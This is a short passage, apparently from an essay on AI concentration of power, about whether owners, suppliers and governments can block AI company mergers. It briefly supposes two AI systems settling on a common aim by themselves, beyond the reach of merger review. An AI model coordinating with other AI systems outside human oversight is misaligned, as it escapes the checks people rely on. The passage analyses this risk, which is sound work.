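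Finally, people may be able to block a merger. Most microbes stay separate for physical reasons. AI companies face few physical obstacles to merging, but owners can refuse to sell, suppliers can cancel contracts and governments can forbid a purchase. Governments could also force companies together, as in Dai's nationalisation scenario. Merger reviews apply to purchases of companies, so they would not cover two AI systems that settled on a common aim by themselves. Competition law also seldom stops a company from winning customers with a better product, so a government would find it much harder to prevent one general system from replacing the others than to prevent a merger of owners.
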